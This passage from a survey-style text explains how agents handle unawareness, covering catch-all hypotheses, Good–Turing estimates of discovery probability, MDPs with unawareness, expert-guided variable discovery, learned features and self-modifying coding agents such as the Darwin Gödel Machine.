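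The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed such hypotheses in 1970 and saw a difficulty with them. To update on evidence, Bayes's rule needs the likelihood of that evidence under each hypothesis. For a catch-all $C$ made up of unformulated hypotheses $H_1, H_2, \dots$, this is an average:

$$P(E\mid C)=\sum_i P(H_i\mid C)\,P(E\mid H_i)$$

The agent can't calculate this average because it can't list the hypotheses, but the result can depend heavily on it. Suppose the filmgoer hears that the film lasts three hours. She expects 5 per cent of thrillers and 1 per cent of comedies to be that long. If she guesses that 0.1 per cent of other films are, her probability for the catch-all drops from 25 per cent to 1 per cent. If she guesses 50 per cent, it rises to 83 per cent. In either case, thriller becomes 7.5 times as likely as comedy, because the catch-all's likelihood doesn't affect their ratio.

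Shimony's remedy was to calculate probabilities only within the limits of a particular investigation. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) developed a related approach, open-minded Bayesianism. According to *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024), the catch-all stays on the list with an indefinite probability or none at all, and the agent states its other probabilities on the assumption that one of its explicit hypotheses is true. When someone formulates a new theory, it joins the explicit hypotheses, and the probabilities of the earlier ones keep the same ratios to each other.

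This makes the agent's conclusions more modest. The learner in the last section, which became practically certain that a fair coin had a bias of 0.6, would now conclude only that 0.6 is far more probable than 0.2, if either is right. But a decision may depend on whether either is right. Without a probability for the catch-all, the agent can't calculate the value of a test that might reveal a third hypothesis.

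De Canson thinks the retreat is unnecessary. She defends orthodox Bayesianism, on which an agent's probabilities cover a fixed space of all possibilities and change only by conditioning when it learns that something is true. On this view the catch-all is required, because an agent with a probability for "thriller or comedy" must also have one for its negation, which is the catch-all.

De Canson's opponents argue that nobody can assign a probability to a hypothesis without knowing what it says. She answers with the example of someone who receives a wrapped book. The recipient can think of only two genres, novels and poetry, but knows that the giver loves experimental literature. The recipient can reasonably think the book is probably neither, without being able to say what else it might be. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories later turned out to be false can be fairly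 confident that the true theory is not among those proposed so far. De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses are often just as hard to judge. For example, someone with no training in physics understands "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory".

On her account, awareness growth is always refinement. The recipient who first hears of short stories used to lump together everything that was neither a novel nor poetry, and can now divide that category into short stories and everything else. An advantage of this view is that every old possibility remains, so there is no puzzle about whether "novel" still means the same thing.

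The examples show that a catch-all can have a reasonable probability, but they give less reason to think that its likelihoods can be reasonable too. The giver's taste is evidence about unfamiliar genres as a group, but the filmgoer has no similar evidence about how long unfamiliar films last. A range of probabilities may suit her better than a single number, an option de Canson mentions but doesn't pursue. De Canson's account also concerns how to represent awareness growth, so it doesn't settle how the filmgoer should revise her old beliefs when she starts to think about dialogue.

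Steele and Stefánsson also object that defining the catch-all as everything outside the list seems to require a grasp of the complete set of possibilities, which the agent lacks. They concede that this objection may prove too much, since people have opinions about many things they can't spell out. They still disagree with de Canson about agents who don't suspect that anything is missing. Steele and Stefánsson want to model the agent's own view of things, which in this case contains no catch-all.

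### Planning for a discovery one cannot describe

Other agents suspect that something is missing, and *Beyond Uncertainty* opens with a puzzle about them. People can't predict what they will become aware of, because they would then already be aware of it. Yet they can often tell when a discovery is likely, such as when they try a new technology or face an unusually complicated decision. The puzzle becomes manageable once an agent separates the chance of making a discovery from what the discovery will be.

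Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, make this separation by adding a consequence called "none of the above". Two acts and two known consequences then give nine states instead of four, and five of the nine are only partly describable because at least one act leads to "none of the above". If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are sixteen states, of which nine are fully describable and seven are partly describable, up from five.

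A discovery can increase or decrease an agent's sense of its own ignorance. Each newly mapped region of the Earth left fewer to find, while the discovery of DNA's structure answered some questions and raised others that nobody had thought to ask. Karni and Vierø's model allows for both, so it has no fixed rule for how much probability should remain on "none of the above".

Karni and Vierø require that someone could settle every bet the agent considers. For example, a bet can't promise an unknown consequence if a film turns out to be a comedy, because nobody would know what to hand over. A bet can promise whatever the agent discovers, as long as it pays only in states where the agent discovers something. Preferences among these bets reveal what Karni and Vierø call the "utility of the unknown", which is high for someone excited by surprises and low for someone who fears them.

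Steele and Stefánsson apply similar reasoning to a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Suppose a policymaker values the plan at +10 on average across the results she can describe, and doing nothing at 0. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a result she can't describe, and she rejects the plan. If she maximises expected utility, then $0.8\times 10+0.2\,u<0$, so she must value the unknown result at less than −40. She can base that number on how the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies turned out, rather than on a general dislike of surprises.

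The method compares the agent's overall choice with her choice given the results she can fully describe. It fails if she suspects that every result she has listed leaves out some important detail, because then she has no fully described results to use in the comparison.

An agent that expects to become more aware can also ask what it will believe afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle called Awareness Reflection, by which the agent's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have:

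$$P(A)=\sum_i P(\text{my later probabilities will be }P_i^+)\;P_i^+(A)$$

Suppose you are planning a trip to the beach and assign probability 0.4 to sunshine, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some weather you haven't thought of. If you were sure that you would lower sunshine to 0.3 once you had identified the missing weather, you would be willing to pay 0.40 today for a ticket that pays 1 if it is sunny, then sell it back for 0.30 after the change. You would lose 0.10 whatever the weather. Steele and Stefánsson construct a series of bets that exploits violations of the principle that your current probabilities should match those you expect to have later, even when you are unsure what you will later believe.

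Awareness Reflection allows the ratio between two probabilities to change, which reverse Bayesianism forbids. Suppose you now assign 0.4 each to sunshine and cloud, and think you are equally likely to end up with 0.6 for sunshine and 0.2 for cloud, or with 0.2 and 0.6. The average for each is still 0.4, so you satisfy Awareness Reflection. But you are certain that the ratio between them, now 1 to 1, will become either 3 to 1 or 1 to 3.

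The principle applies only when the agent becomes aware of a new possibility and nothing else distorts its judgement. It also requires the agent to have probabilities for its own future opinions, which is difficult before a radical discovery. And it constrains the agent's beliefs before the discovery, so the agent still has no general rule for forming new beliefs afterwards.

### Goals stated in old terms

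Awareness growth can unsettle an agent's goals as well as its beliefs. Suppose a designer gives the conservationist's task to a program and assigns a value of 10 if the prickly pear is gone and 0 if it isn't. The program later learns to distinguish two ways for the cactus to be gone, one with the native plants intact and one with them eaten, but the designer hasn't assigned a separate value to either.

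A more drastic change can leave a goal without a clear meaning, because nothing in the agent's new model of the world plainly corresponds to what it was supposed to pursue. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011. An agent's ontology is the set of states or objects it uses to model its world. One approach he explored is to look for a correspondence between the old and new states under which the two models behave as similarly as possible. Each new state then takes its value from the old states it corresponds to.

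The program would probably assign a value of 10 to both new states. The old model tracked only the cactus, and if the fate of the native plants has no effect on the cactus, both new states correspond equally well to "prickly pear gone". The old goal gave no weight to native plants, and the procedure preserves this. The designer might have wanted 10 for one state and −50 for the other, but had not thought of native plants when choosing the values, so the program cannot recover that preference from the old goal, however well it matches the two models.

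## Estimating and searching for what has not been found

An agent that suspects its list is incomplete has to decide whether to keep searching. The decision depends on the discovery probability, the chance that the next search reveals something not on the list. An agent can sometimes estimate this chance from its record of past searches, without knowing anything about what it has missed.

### Counting what has turned up once

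Suppose a conservationist traps 100 insects, and ten of them belong to species she has caught exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that her next insect belongs to a new species is 10/100, or 10 per cent. In general, the estimate is $\hat R_n=U_n/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $U_n$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea during the Second World War while working on the German Enigma cipher.

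It works because, if the catches are independent and come from the same population, each of the 100 insects was equally likely to be the last one she caught. The last insect would have been a discovery only if none of the other 99 belonged to its species, which is true of 10 of the 100. The last catch therefore had about a 10 per cent chance of being a discovery, and the next one has almost the same chance.

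For a species that makes up a share $p$ of the population, the chance that she misses it in $n$ catches and then catches it next is $p(1-p)^n$. The chance that she catches it exactly once in $n$, divided by $n$, is $p(1-p)^{n-1}$. The two differ by a factor of $1-p$, which is close to 1 for rare species. Across all species, these differences add up to an average overestimate of at most $1/n$, or one percentage point here.

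A single estimate can be much further off. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true discovery probability exceeds the estimate by no more than

$$(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

and falls below it by no more than this plus $1/n$. With 100 insects and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 51 percentage points, so the true chance could be anything up to 61 per cent. With 10,000 insects it is about 5 points. The bound has to cover every possible population, and the simulations in the same paper suggest that the estimate is often more accurate than this.

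The estimate assumes that observations are independent and that the population stays the same. If the conservationist moves her traps to another forest, her old record is of little use for predicting the next catch. She must also be able to tell when two insects belong to the same species. A warehouse robot that treats every camera image as a new kind of thing has seen each kind once, so it would always estimate a 100 per cent chance that the next image will show something new.

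Even a correct estimate gives only the total probability of the unseen kinds. The 10 per cent could be 20 species with a share of 0.5 per cent each or 10,000 with 0.001 per cent each, and the estimate doesn't show whether any of them is worth finding. It does give the conservationist a well-founded probability for one catch-all, "the next insect is something else". The method can't give a well-founded probability for "the true theory is one that nobody has formulated", because no one draws true theories repeatedly from a fixed population.

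### How far ahead the record can predict

In 1956, Good and Toulmin extended the method to many further observations. Let $\Phi_i$ be the number of species seen exactly $i$ times in $n$ observations, and suppose the agent makes $tn$ more. The predicted number of new species is

$$t\Phi_1-t^2\Phi_2+t^3\Phi_3-\cdots$$

The first term multiplies the present discovery probability, $\Phi_1/n$, by the number of further observations. This probability falls as the agent finds new species, and the other terms correct for the decline. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) notes that the formula reduces to the Good–Turing estimate for one further observation. Like that estimate, the formula requires no assumption about how common the different species are.

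*Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) retells the best-known example. The naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and caught 118 species once, 74 twice, and so on. Two more years of trapping corresponds to $t=1$, for which the sum $118-74+44-24+\cdots$ predicts 75 new species.

For four more years, $t=2$, and the formula becomes unreliable. Corbet caught six species exactly 15 times, and their term alone would add $6\times2^{15}$, or about 197,000 species, to the prediction. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, but *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (2017) points out that its variance rises rapidly once the new sample is as large as the old one. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proves that, for new samples up to that size, the formula's worst-case error is within a factor of two of the lowest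 possible.

Later estimators predict further ahead by giving the higher terms less weight. According to *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021), after an agent has made $n$ observations, one of these estimators gives reliable predictions for up to about $n \log n$ more, and no estimator can extend this range. Ignoring constants, 10,000 observations support predictions for roughly 90,000 more.

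The limit exists because a record contains almost no evidence about very rare kinds. Suppose a forest has 1,000 species that each make up one insect in a million. In 90 per cent of cases, a sample of 100 insects includes none of these species and looks the same as a sample from a forest without them. But a million further catches would reveal about 630 of these species.

### Choosing where to search

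An agent with several places to search can estimate the discovery probability of each. Bubeck and his co-authors studied this problem to help power grid operators, who have only minutes to find which of more than 100,000 possible faults could cause a collapse. The operators can't simulate every fault, but they have several "experts", programs that each propose faults at random, with different probabilities. The operators must choose which expert to query next.

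An ordinary bandit rule would favour the expert that proposes dangerous faults most often, but each fault is only worth finding once. Suppose one expert has proposed dangerous faults in 60 of 100 requests, but only two of these faults came up exactly once. Another has done so in 15 of 100 requests, and 12 of its faults came up exactly once. The first expert is mostly repeating itself, and its next request has about a 2 per cent chance of producing a new dangerous fault, compared with 12 per cent for the second.

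The resulting rule, Good-UCB, asks the expert with the highest value of

$$\hat R_i+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4t)}{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of requests made to expert $i$ so far, $t$ is the round and $C$ sets the size of the exploration bonus. $\hat R_i$ is the Good–Turing estimate, counting only dangerous faults that this expert has proposed once and no other expert has proposed at all.

A mistake does less harm here than in an ordinary bandit problem. If the agent asks the poorer expert, it can still find the faults it missed by asking the better one later. Bubeck and colleagues call this a "restoring property". They prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{Kt\log t}$ for $K$ experts that never propose the same dangerous fault, but explain that this bound is misleading over long periods, because any reasonable strategy eventually finds everything and so catches up with the best strategy.

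A good rule for choosing which expert to ask reduces the number of requests needed. Suppose each expert draws uniformly from its own collection of $N$ items, of which a share $q_i$ is worth finding, and the agent wants undiscovered worthwhile items to make up at most $\lambda$ of each collection. For large collections, the best strategy needs about $N\sum\ln(q_i/\lambda)$ requests, summed over the experts with $q_i>\lambda$. Good-UCB matches this in the limit of large $N$. Asking all $K$ experts equally often takes about $NK\ln(q_{\max}/\lambda)$ requests, where $q_{\max}$ is the largest share. One simulation of Good-UCB used seven experts with shares of 51.2 per cent, 25.6 per cent and so on, halving down to 0.8 per cent. With $N=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the formulas give about 132,000 requests for the best strategy and 275,000 for equal sampling.

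In the simulations, Good-UCB clearly beat equal sampling even with only 128 items per expert, though at that size it did much worse than a strategy that knew the true discovery probabilities. It also beat equal sampling in a test that met none of the analysis's assumptions, in which five overlapping experts proposed random numbers and the goal was to find primes.

Good-UCB can discover only what some expert is able to propose. In a bandit problem with infinitely many options, the agent can always obtain a new one. Suppose the average rewards of new options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each play gives a reward of 1 or 0. A simple rule is to play each option until it first gives 0 and then replace it, unless it has already given 1 $\sqrt T$ times in a row, where $T$ is the total number of plays. The agent keeps the first option that does so for all remaining plays.

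Over 10,000 rounds, the agent looks for an option that pays 100 times in a row. A new option has a 1/101 chance of doing this, so the agent discards 100 options on average, losing one reward on each. The option it keeps fails about once in 102 rounds. In total, the agent earns about 200 fewer rewards than it would from an option that always pays. The agent never runs out of new options, but it knows where to get them and how good they tend to be, so it can calculate what another one is worth. An advertising program could use such a rule if a designer kept supplying new banners.

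### An action that reveals other actions

In Halpern and colleagues' MDPs with unawareness, the agent can take a special action, *explore*, in every state. Exploring leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action that the agent didn't know it could take. In chess, for example, exploring means thinking. Thinking wastes time if the player comes up with nothing new, so the model gives a lower reward for failed exploration than for successful exploration.

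The discovery function $D(j,t)$ is the probability that the $t$-th attempt reveals a new action, given that $j$ actions remain to be found in that state and the previous $t-1$ attempts found none. Halpern and his co-authors assume that $D$ doesn't fall as $j$ rises, since it should be no harder to find something when more is missing. How $D$ changes with $t$ depends on the task:

- Someone looking for the power button on a new phone has less surface left to check after each failure, so $D$ rises.
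- A mathematician who keeps failing to find a proof becomes more doubtful that there is one, so $D$ falls.
- An agent that tests random candidates from a fixed collection has the same chance each time, so $D$ is constant.

Persistence doesn't guarantee success. Suppose there is only one state, and the agent knows an action that pays $r_1$. It also knows that exactly one other action exists and pays more, $r_2$, but has no idea what that action is. Let $D(1,t)=1/(t+1)^2$, so the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, and so on. The probability that the first $t$ attempts all fail is

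$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{k+2}{k+1}=\frac{1}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+2}{2}=\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

because almost everything cancels. The result is 0.75 after one attempt, 0.545 after ten and 0.5005 after a thousand. It never reaches one half, so the agent is more likely than not to miss the better action however long it explores. Its expected reward per round can't exceed $(r_1+r_2)/2$.

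Whether the agent is certain to discover something eventually depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities. Each attempt multiplies the chance of having found nothing by $1-D(1,t)$, which is at most $e^{-D(1,t)}$, so that chance is at most $e^{-\sum D(1,t)}$. If the sum grows without limit, the chance goes to zero. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, some chance of permanent failure always remains. In the example, the sum never exceeds 0.645.

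Halpern and colleagues turn this into a general result. If $\sum_t D(1,t)$ diverges, an agent can learn to act almost optimally. If the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee a reward within some fixed distance of the optimum in every MDP that fits what the agent knows, provided that:

1. $D(1,t)<1$ for every $t$,
2. the agent starts out aware of at least two states,
3. some actions are missing from its list, and
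4. the highest possible reward exceeds what the known actions can earn.

The negative result holds even if the agent knows all the states, the number of actions, the highest possible reward and everything about the actions on its list. The second condition is included because, with several states, the worst case leaves only one action to find in the state that matters. In a task with one state, all $j$ missing actions are in that state, so the sum that must be finite is $\sum_t D(j,t)$.

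Learning takes polynomial time if the sum over $T$ attempts grows at least as fast as $\ln T$. If the sum grows only like $\ln\ln T$, learning takes time exponential in $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the agent accepts.

### When to stop looking

URMAX, the algorithm that achieves the positive result, works like R-MAX, the optimistic planner that tries each unknown action a set number of times, but it also limits how often the agent explores for new actions. In each state, it allows $K_0$ attempts, the smallest number for which

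$$\sum_{t=1}^{K_0}D(1,t)\ge\ln\frac{4N}{\delta}$$

where $N$ is the number of states. If an action is missing from a state, the chance that all $K_0$ attempts fail to reveal one is then at most $\delta/4N$. After those attempts, URMAX sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so the agent stops.

With ten states and $\delta=0.05$, the sum must reach $\ln 800$, about 6.68, and the chance of missing an action in any one state is at most 1 in 800.

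| Discovery function $D(1,t)$ | Sum after 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed in each state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 669 |
| $1/(t+1)$ | 6.49 | about 1,220 |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | 0.64 | no number is enough |

An agent that knows five actions in a state usually can't tell whether there is a sixth. The URMAX algorithm doesn't need to be given the number of states or actions, or the highest reward. It starts with low guesses for these values and gradually raises them. Between increases, it follows its best policy long enough to keep its average reward high.

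This works only because $D$ does not fall as the number of missing actions rises. Halpern and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with $D(j,t)=1/(t+j)$, for which the chance of $t$ failures in a row is $j/(t+j)$. If the agent knows that at most ten actions are missing, 190 failures in a row leave at most a 5 per cent chance that any remain. Without such a limit, a long run of failures would be no reason to stop, because the number of missing actions could be nine times the number of attempts, and the agent would then have found nothing 90 per cent of the time.

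### Whether a known chance of discovery is still unawareness

The agent in this framework receives $D$ as an input, so it knows that exploring will either succeed or fail and how likely each result is. Its ignorance therefore looks like ordinary uncertainty. Halpern and colleagues suggest imagining two copies of each state, one reached when exploration succeeds and the other when it fails. Exploring is then an uncertain action in an ordinary MDP, unusual only because success adds to the agent's list of actions.

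One can answer that knowing the chance of discovering an action is different from knowing what the action is. The agent in the example knows that a better action exists and how much reward it gives, but can't take that action or plan the steps that would lead to it. The framework therefore captures part of the original problem, but it leaves out the harder part, which is estimating the probability of discovery when it isn't given.

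Halpern and colleagues always list $D$, the agent's "subjective probability" of finding a new action, as an input. The agent must also realise that some actions may be missing. If it doesn't, they say, it can ignore those actions, since it isn't aware of any reason to look for them. The driver who has never heard of the new railway station is in this position unless she suspects that there are ways to travel she doesn't know about.

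The guarantee can fail if $D$ is wrong, even if $D$ is called subjective. Suppose the agent believes that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, but the true function is $1/(t+1)^2$. It stops after 669 attempts, which had slightly more than an even chance of missing an existing action. If it began with even odds that an action was missing, it now puts the probability at 0.1 per cent, whereas the correct $D$ would give 33 per cent.

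In some tasks, the designer can work out $D$. Halpern and colleagues mention robotic helicopters, whose possible control movements can be divided into a finite number of combinations. Testing these at random gives a constant discovery probability. But the designer could list every combination in advance. The agent wouldn't know which ones are useful, but its representation would include all of them.

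### A robot that searches for ways to walk

Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, apply this interpretation of unawareness to a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joints. The robot has to get from the centre of an arena to its edge, five metres away. It changes posture by varying six joints in its legs and ankles, and an action is a sequence of four postures. With three positions per joint, there are $3^6=729$ postures and $729^4$ sequences, or about 282 billion, most of which make the robot fall over. The robot explores by testing a sequence, and adds it to its list of actions if it managed to move without falling.

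Rong and her co-authors ran URMAX for 24 hours in each of three settings. In one, an expert gave hints in advance: which directions to move the joints, how to stand up, and that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too.

| Search | Possible sequences | Useful sequences found | Best average progress (metres per action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, two positions per joint | 17 million | 131 | 0.043 |
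| Random, three positions per joint | 282 billion | 89 | 0.068 |
| With expert hints | 6.6 trillion | 180 | 0.084 |

The robot learned more than 15 stable ways of walking, and the best one went backwards. A program that tried random sequences of actions for the same amount of time never got further than 34 centimetres before falling. Another, which kept repeating each useful sequence, found one stable but very slow walk.

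The experiment shows that an agent can add useful movements to its list by searching for them, but it is weaker evidence about which search is best. Each setting had only one trial, and the expert's version also divided the ankle positions more finely. Rong and colleagues write that finer divisions led to more useful actions, but their table lists fewer useful actions with three positions per joint than with two. They also report that bad hints made the robot do worse than random search.

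### Learning missing factors from an expert

Innes and Lascarides designed an agent that starts with a short list of variables and actions. It can neither observe a variable nor take an action that is missing from the list. An expert can reveal things to the agent that it would never discover by trying actions itself. The agent adds to its list in three ways.

The expert may tell the agent that another action, possibly one new to it, would have been better at its last step. To avoid constant interruptions, she speaks only when the agent is doing badly enough and some time has passed since her last advice.

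Two pieces of advice may also seem to contradict each other. Suppose the agent is fetching coffee and doesn't know about rain. The expert tells it to take an umbrella one day and to leave without one on another. Both days look the same to the agent, so it concludes that they differ in some way it can't describe, and asks the expert to name a variable whose value differed between the two days. She needs to name only one, and that may resolve the conflict.

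Rewards can reveal a gap in the same way. If the agent receives different rewards in states that it describes identically, no reward function in its current vocabulary can fit them all. The agent then asks for a variable that affects the reward.

The agent keeps much of what it has learned when its list of variables grows. For every action and variable, it assigns probabilities to possible explanations, which are sets of other variables that matter. When it learns of a new variable, it splits each explanation's probability in a fixed proportion between a version that leaves the new variable out and one that includes it. With a split of 0.9 to 0.1, an explanation with probability 0.6 becomes one with probability 0.54 that leaves the variable out and one with probability 0.06 that includes it. The explanations that leave it out keep their ratios to one another, as they should under reverse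 Bayesianism.

Innes and Lascarides tested the agent on a coffee-fetching task with 256 combinations of state and action, and on a factory task with 774,144, where it began aware of only one of the 14 variables and four of the 14 actions. It reached near-optimal behaviour on both tasks, faster than a version that discarded its estimates after each discovery. When a more tolerant expert supervised the coffee task, the agent typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella. Staying dry added little to its reward, so its policy was good enough without the umbrella that the expert gave no advice.

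With this method, an agent can use contradictions in its record to notice that a variable is missing, but it can't identify the variable without the expert. Innes and Lascarides assume that the expert is cooperative, infallible and fully informed about the task, so the agent discovers only what she already knows.

### What a newly met state is worth

An agent may also reach a state it didn't know existed. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose giving that state the average value of the known ones. If the known states have estimated values of 2, 4 and 9, a new one starts at 5, and the agent corrects this from experience. Zhu, Yang and colleagues prove that regret still grows no faster than about the square root of the number of episodes, as it does with the best methods for agents that know every state from the start.

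The proof depends on what Zhu and colleagues call the "homeland condition", that with high probability no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. The condition is necessary because the learning algorithm relies on optimistic estimates, and the average value of known states is an optimistic estimate for a new state only if that state is no better than average. This excludes the discoveries that matter most, such as a railway station better than any of the driver's usual stops. R-MAX gives every untried action the maximum reward, so its estimates for new states are optimistic without this condition.

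The proof also assumes that every action in every state has some chance of leading directly to every other state. With 10,000 episodes of ten steps each and $\delta=0.05$, that chance must be at least 0.41 per cent. Whatever an agent does in such a world, it will with high probability find all the states within 100 episodes. The result doesn't apply to the chain of 20 states with red and blue buttons, because no button in state 1 leads directly to state 15. Zhu and colleagues also keep the list of actions fixed. Their main text contains proofs but no experiments.

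### Discoveries that lead to others

If nobody can supply the discovery probability, an agent could try to estimate it from its past discoveries. The Good–Turing estimate does this for an unchanging population, but one discovery often makes others possible. Once the driver has found the railway station, she can discover the towns its trains go to.

Tria and co-authors (2014), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, model this with an urn that starts with $N_0$ balls, all of different colours. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour, and puts it back with $\rho$ more balls of that colour. If the colour has never come up before, they also add $\nu+1$ balls in colours that were never in the urn. After $t$ draws that have produced $K$ different colours, the chance that the next colour is new is

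$$\frac{N_0+\nu K}{N_0+\rho t+(\nu+1)K}$$

Each discovery increases the number of undrawn colours in the urn, while repeated draws add balls in familiar colours. If $\nu<\rho$, the number of discoveries grows roughly like $t^{\nu/\rho}$, so they become rarer but never stop. If $\nu>\rho$, discoveries continue at a steady rate. Tria and her co-authors found similar growth patterns in the words of texts, the songs people listen to online, Wikipedia edits and the tags people give to web pages.

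An agent that treats such a process as an unchanging population will underestimate what is left to find. With $\rho=4$ and $\nu=2$, the rules of the urn imply that the true discovery probability is eventually 1.75 times the Good–Turing estimate. If colours seen exactly once make up 4 per cent of the draws, the estimate is 4 per cent, but the chance that the next colour is new is about 7 per cent. The estimate is too low because drawing a colour makes it more likely to come up again. Colours are therefore seen a second time sooner than they would be in a fixed population, which reduces the number seen exactly once, on which the estimate is based.

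Past rates can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose $\rho=2$ and $\nu=4$, so in the long run 40 per cent of draws reveal a new colour. If discoveries then stopped adding new colours to the urn, as might happen in a research field that has run out of new questions, the agent's record would look the same at first. The rate would begin to fall only as the agent used up the undrawn colours already in the urn.

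Dependence between discoveries also affects an agent's decision to stop looking. The function $D(j,t)$ depends on how many actions are missing from a state and how often the agent has explored there, but not on what it has found elsewhere. Suppose the driver searches at home for a faster way to work and gives up after 669 failures, before she has heard of the station. She had no chance of thinking of the train, so her failures gave no evidence about whether a faster route existed. Discovering the station gives her a reason to search at home again, but she would not do so if she relied on a count that marked her home as fully explored.

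## Building new representations

The agents in the last section got their new options from an expert who named the missing variable or a designer who laid out every movement the robot might test. An agent without such help has to build its own concepts and actions. It can combine parts it already has into a reusable unit, learn new features from raw data, or change the language it uses to describe candidates.

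### Reusable parts

*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that writes programs and names the fragments that keep recurring in them. It starts with a few basic operations and a set of small tasks, such as sorting a list or drawing a figure, and repeats three phases:

1. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network suggests which operations are likely to help.
2. In one sleep phase, it looks for fragments that its solutions share and adds the useful ones to its library as new operations.
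3. In another sleep phase, it samples "fantasy" programs from the enlarged library and trains the network to infer a program's operations from the task it solves.

A fragment is worth adding if it reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. Suppose ten solutions contain the same six-operation fragment. Naming it adds six operations to the library but removes five from each solution, for a net saving of 44.

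Shorter solutions are much easier to find. With 10 operations, there are a trillion possible sequences of 12. If two units of three operations each are named and added to the library, it has 12 items. A 12-operation solution built entirely from those two units is only four items long, so there are $12^4$, or about 21,000, sequences to search.

The gain was far larger for the system's sorting program. It takes 32 function calls when written in the original operations, and the system's designers estimated that blind search would need more than $10^{72}$ years to find it. Given a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, the system first built units for vector arithmetic, then one for inverse-square laws, which it used for both gravity and electric force.

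Library learning needs some initial successes, because if the waking search solves nothing, the sleep phases have no fragments to collect. Similarly, the model in the rewrite-grammar study learned to compress sequences of steps only if it had already seen enough of them.

A robot can build reusable actions in a similar way, even without a task. In a method that Benjamin Eysenbach and co-authors published in 2018, the agent draws a skill number $z$ at random and acts on it for an episode. A second network tries to guess $z$ from the states $s$ that the agent visits, and the agent's reward is

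$$\ln q(z\mid s)-\ln p(z)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct number and $p$ is the chance of drawing it. With 20 skills, a guess no better than chance gives a reward of 0, while a confident correct guess ($q=0.9$) gives 2.9. The agent therefore learns skills that lead to recognisably different places. Simulated bodies learned to walk and jump this way without any reward for doing so. If each skill lasts 50 steps, a planner needs only 20 decisions for a task of 1,000 steps. But the network can reward only differences that it can see in $s$.

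### Features learned from data

The warehouse robot that drove off the loading dock had no feature for whether a truck was parked there. Its camera recorded the truck as a pattern of pixels, so the robot could have learned the feature. Suppose the robot practises in a simulator, using a network in which an encoder turns each image into a few numbers and a predictor uses those numbers to forecast the reward for driving forward.

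At first, the encoder outputs the same numbers for a dock with a truck and a dock without one. The reward for crossing is 1 if a truck is there and 0 if it isn't. If a truck is there half of the time, the best single prediction is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce this error. Any small change that makes the encoder's output differ between the two images lets the predictor separate the two cases slightly, so training strengthens that difference. The error approaches zero as one of the encoder's numbers, or a combination of them, comes to indicate whether a truck is there.

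Innes and Lascarides's agent also detected when situations it described identically gave different rewards, but it had to ask an expert how they differed. The robot does not need an expert because its raw input already contains the information that distinguishes them. DeepMind's MuZero learned its features by predicting rewards, the value of positions and its own choice of moves. It matched the earlier program AlphaZero at chess, Go and shogi, although its planner did not have the rules.

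A feature that doesn't improve any forecast during training gets no such push. If the simulator always had a truck at the dock, the robot would never learn to look for one. A robot with no camera could not learn the feature from any amount of data if its other sensors gave the same readings whether or not a truck was there.

### Rewriting the agent's own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will increase its expected utility. Such proofs are rarely available for practical software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), tests each change instead. It works on coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and the program that gives the model its tools, and proceeds as follows:

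1. An archive starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
3. The parent examines a record of its failures and modifies its own code to produce a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

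The system started with an agent that solved 20 per cent of the test problems on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and produced one that solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Versions of the system without the archive, or without self-modifying agents, did significantly worse.

The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files. Each tool is an action the agent can take, so the later agents had actions the first one lacked. But the language model's weights stayed fixed, and so did the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

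Later systems change some of what this one held fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Hyperagents, which also makes the modification procedure editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. By this measure, an agent that scores 30 per cent but whose descendants average 45 per cent is a better parent than one that scores 40 per cent but whose descendants average 20 per cent.

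### A maze that punishes progress

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps low-scoring agents because a good solution may develop from bad ones. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this with simulated robots in a maze. Their search began with random controllers, selected some, and made slightly altered copies of them.

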